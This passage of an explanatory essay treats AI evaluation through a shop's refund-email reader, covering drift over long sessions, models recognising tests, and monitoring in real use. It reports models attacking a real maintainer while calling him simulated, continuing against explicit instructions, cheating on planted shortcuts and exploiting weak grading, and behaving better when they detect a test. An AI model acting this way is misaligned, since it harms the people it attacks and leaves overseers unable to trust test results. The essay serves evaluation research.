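If the shop runs both models on the same emails, it can compare individual errors as well as averages. Suppose the old model got ten emails wrong and the new one gets eight wrong, including two that both missed. The new model has corrected eight errors and introduced six. A split of eight to six could easily be chance, so the shop cannot tell which model is better overall. But it can read the six new errors, and if all of them are on Italian emails, it may want to keep the old model for Italian customers.

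If the shop rewrites its prompt for each new model until the score on these 1,000 emails is high enough, the score will partly reflect how the prompt was fitted to those emails. The shop should set aside some labelled emails and use them only for the final measurement.

### Drift in long sessions

A model's behaviour can also change within a single session, although its weights stay the same. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 about the real maintainer it had attacked. The further the model was into its task, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence did not support this. A test that stopped early would have missed some of the change.

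Bhardwaj's drift theorem is meant to limit such changes. It describes an agent by a drift score D, which measures how far its recent mix of actions has moved from the mix in a reference session where it kept its contract. Bhardwaj assumes that the score changes over time t according to this equation:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts when nothing corrects it. The recovery rate γ is the strength of the correction for each unit of drift, and σ dW adds random fluctuations. On average, drift stops rising when the two effects balance, so α = γD and therefore:

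expected D = α/γ

For example, with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1 per turn, an agent that starts at 0 has an expected drift of about 0.13 after 10 turns and 0.19 after 30, approaching a limit of 0.2. Doubling γ would halve the limit to 0.1. The score keeps fluctuating around the limit with a standard deviation of σ/√(2γ), so stronger correction also makes large deviations rarer.

The mathematics is standard, but the proof assumes that the equation describes agents rather than deriving it from how language models work. Corrections may not grow in proportion to drift, and an agent's behaviour may change all at once when it reads a hostile email. The equation also lets D fall below 0 or rise above 1, although the real score always stays within that range.

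Bhardwaj highlights the case where recovery is faster than drift (γ > α), because the expected drift is then below 1. But the drift score never exceeds 1 for any agent, so this bound rules out almost nothing. A useful bound needs actual values for α and γ. Bhardwaj treats γ as a design choice, but it also depends on how the model responds to corrections. The shop would have to measure both rates and remeasure them after each change of model.

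The paper reports drift below 0.27 in extended sessions, an observation about the tested models that would be just as informative without the theorem. In the main experiment, which had only six turns per session, average drift ranged from 0.073 to 0.154. For all seven models, average drift was within 0.001 of the average share of clauses that the agent broke. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the full score should, by default, give that share a weight of 0.6 and the change in the mix of actions a weight of 0.4. The match suggests that the change in actions, which the theorem is about, did not contribute separately to the reported scores.

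An average also cannot show whether behaviour got worse during the session. If GPT-5.2 broke one of its twelve clauses at every turn, as its violation counts suggest, it would score about 0.08 throughout without drifting. To detect drift, testers should run sessions as long as those in real use and report the success rate at each stage.

### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues do not conclude that Anthropic solved the problem after Mythos 5, although the table of attack attempts seems to show this. The later models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at detecting such tests. AISI attached a similar caveat to tests in which neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7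 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research.

A small experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a planted shortcut. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark, with flaws that nobody had planted. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

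Recognising a test can also make a model do worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not change its performance significantly. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted it substantially in the other. peralice's added line fits this finding, since it mentioned both a test and its subject.

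The refund reader could, for example, mistake an honest complaint for a fraud test and hand it to an employee. The tested success rate would then be too low, and the shop would promise less than it could.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. This awareness may also be most common in the tests that matter most. Anthropic found that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the share rose sharply in scenarios such as resisting shutdown.

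Asking a model about its behaviour is an even weaker test. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted seven models from a summary of the original incident, with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Six of them frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in every run with 16 pieces of such evidence. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

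### Why more tests do not help

When customers' emails change, the shop can collect the new emails and test the reader on those. It cannot correct for a model that recognises tests in the same way, because every further test may contain the same signs. As before, D(x) is the probability of email x and s(x) the reader's chance of handling it correctly. Let s*(x) be that chance in a test. Testing estimates the first of these averages, but the contract is about the second:

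Σ D(x) s*(x) and Σ D(x) s(x)

The earlier rule, which subtracts the distance t between two mixes of emails, holds only if the reader's success on each email is the same in testing and in real use. Without that condition, success can drop even though the two mixes here are identical and t is 0. The shop could count the signs of a test as part of the input, but if those signs never occur in real use, the two sets of inputs do not overlap. The distance t is then 1 and the rule guarantees nothing. A larger test only gives a more precise estimate of average success in testing.

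Comparing models by their test results can favour the model that is better at recognising tests. Suppose two models never attack outsiders when they recognise a test and otherwise attack in 60% of runs. If one recognises 2% of tests and the other 95%, they attack in 59% and 3% of test runs. The second appears about twenty times safer, but both would attack equally often in real use. This is an invented worst case, and AISI's results do not show that Anthropic's newer models work this way.

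If the shop knew how often the model recognised a test, it could allow for it. Suppose the model fails in a share f of all tests and recognises a share r of them. Even if every failure came from a test it did not recognise, its failure rate on those tests would be at most:

f / (1 − r)

With f = 1.7%, the limit is 2.4% if the model recognises 30% of the tests and 17% if it recognises 90%. The limit is useful only if the unrecognised tests resemble real use and the shop can measure r. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Neither figure is a reliable value for r, because the model may have recognised tests without writing it down, and the researchers' question may have suggested the answer.

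Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid in real use, so it could behave worse in the test than in deployment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated, and some models state that they are in a simulation even in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

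### Evidence from real use

The shop can avoid the problem for G6 and G7 by having employees check a random sample of the refunds the reader handles in use, so the model has no separate test to recognise. But employees then discover a wrong refund only after the customer has received it. To limit the cost, the shop could send a new model 1% of its emails at first and increase the share as evidence accumulates. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly wants control of advanced models to depend more on staged release and live monitoring than on tests before release.

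Bhardwaj and colleagues' sequential certificate suits this kind of checking because it stays valid however long the shop watches and does not require sessions to be independent. It belongs to a family of methods that treat evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The shop could use such a method to notice when the reader's error rate rises above 1.7%. It would start with an imaginary €1 and, after each checked email, multiply the amount by 2.966 if the record was wrong or by 0.966 if it was right. While the chance of an error on the next email is at most 1.7%, whatever happened before, the amount does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches €20 is at most 5%. If the error rate rises to 5%, the amount typically reaches €20 after about 140 checked emails. At 20 checks a day, employees would take about a week to notice an unannounced model change that caused this rise.

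Random checks usually miss rare failures, and nobody should wait for a real attack to learn whether a model will carry one out. For both, developers can build tests from recorded traffic, so the model sees the same kind of input as in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment among its methods, and Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track the difference between tests and real use directly. Replaying one email to the refund reader is easy, because a copy of the shop's database can answer any look-up. Long tasks are harder, since a new model may take actions that the recording does not cover, and someone has to invent the results. Järviniemi and colleagues used a language model for this when they restarted the July incident. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that analysis because it recognised the simulation too often.

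For G1 to G5, the shop can rely on the wrapper, which blocks the same actions whether or not the model recognises a test. AISI's researchers also consider it essential to build test environments where a model could do no harm even if it tried.

However, such obstacles affect what a test measures. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical barrier, such as a blocked email connection or a captcha. GPT-5.5's 0% score therefore reflects both the model and those barriers, and the model might attack more often without them. If the shop tests its reader with a €20 refund limit and later raises it to €80, it needs new evidence about what the reader does when larger refunds are possible.
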